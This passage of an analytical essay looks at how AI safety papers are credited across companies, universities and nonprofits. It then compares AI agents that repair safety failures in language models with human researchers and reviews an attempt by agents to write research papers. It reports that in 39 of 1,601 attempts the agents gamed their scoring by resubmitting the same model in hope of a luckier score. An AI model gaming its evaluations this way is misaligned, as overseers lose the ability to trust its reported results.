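Nonprofits, fellowship programmes and government institutes do a good deal of safety research, and a count with only two categories, universities and companies, cannot classify them. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that repairs safety failures in language models. Zhang was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, Sleight was at Constellation, a nonprofit research centre, and Benton was at Anthropic. A fractional count credits companies with two-thirds of the paper if a fellow counts as company staff, and one-third if the fellowship counts as a separate training programme.

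The study by Chen and colleagues raises the same problem. Chen lists both the fellowship and Anthropic, Wen is at Berkeley, and Kirchner is at Anthropic. Companies get two-thirds of the credit if the fellowship counts as part of Anthropic, and half if it doesn't.

The any-author rule avoids this problem, because both papers have at least one author on Anthropic's staff. But it treats a small company link the same as a large one. Kasirzadeh lists both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind, so the comparison of safety and ethics papers by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counts as a company paper, though a fractional count would give the company a quarter of it.

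Other teams have almost nobody from a company. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has 24 authors. Eleven are at universities, six are at the UK's AI Security Institute, five are independent and two are at small research organisations. One of the university authors also lists a private laboratory. If the only sectors were academia and industry, most of this paper would probably count as academic, although fewer than half of its authors work at a university.

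The classification of nonprofits and fellowships probably has little effect on the sector shares for the conference papers as a whole. MATS led only 2% of them, so moving all its papers from one sector to another would change the shares by at most two percentage points. The classification would matter more in a narrower collection, such as papers by dedicated safety organisations. Counting nonprofits and fellowships as academic keeps the company share low, while counting fellows in company-run programmes as company staff raises it.

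### AI systems as researchers

A sector's share of papers is a rough guide to who did the research only if people did it. AI agents now do part of the work, and that work is counted under the sector of the people who run them.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed methods, trained a small model for about 30 minutes per attempt and shared the results. A method's score on each test was the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that it closed, so raising a model from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five tests, which was zero if any test showed no improvement.

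The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also did better than the untrained model on tests the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

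The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero after the team excluded those that damaged the model's general abilities. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human figure is used. Anthropic compares the agents' 85% on deception with an average of 20% for six human proposals, but also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

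The agents have a clearer advantage in cost. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The agents' figure excludes the computing needed to train the small models.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

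Kirgis and colleagues gave the same model a harder kind of task, which was to write papers on the research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional compute credits. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

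The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left over half of the $3,000 unspent. When an AI reviewer criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Two questions are also a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

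The two studies agree better than their headlines suggest, because the agents in the first had a score to improve, while those in the second had to decide what evidence would answer a question, and failed. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of alignment research is of this second type, with vague tasks that are hard to supervise. They worry that automated research could look convincing but contain errors that neither the agents nor the people checking them notice, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such work.

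It is unclear which sector automation will favour. Anthropic has released the software for its automated researchers, as have Zhang and colleagues. The small models are free to download, and each attempt takes half an hour on one GPU, so a university group could run similar experiments if it could pay the fees. Many groups can't easily pay them, because most academic AI researchers have no budget even for cloud computing.

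Automation also makes paper counts a less reliable measure of research. The agents wrote 1,601 short papers, one for every method they tried, but a count by sector treats the whole project as one paper. If a university team ran the same software on Claude, its paper would count as purely academic, even though a company's model had done much of the work.

Developers can also use agents in ways that outsiders can't. Chen and colleagues had agents running on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. No outside team can repeat this experiment, because Anthropic has not released the early version.
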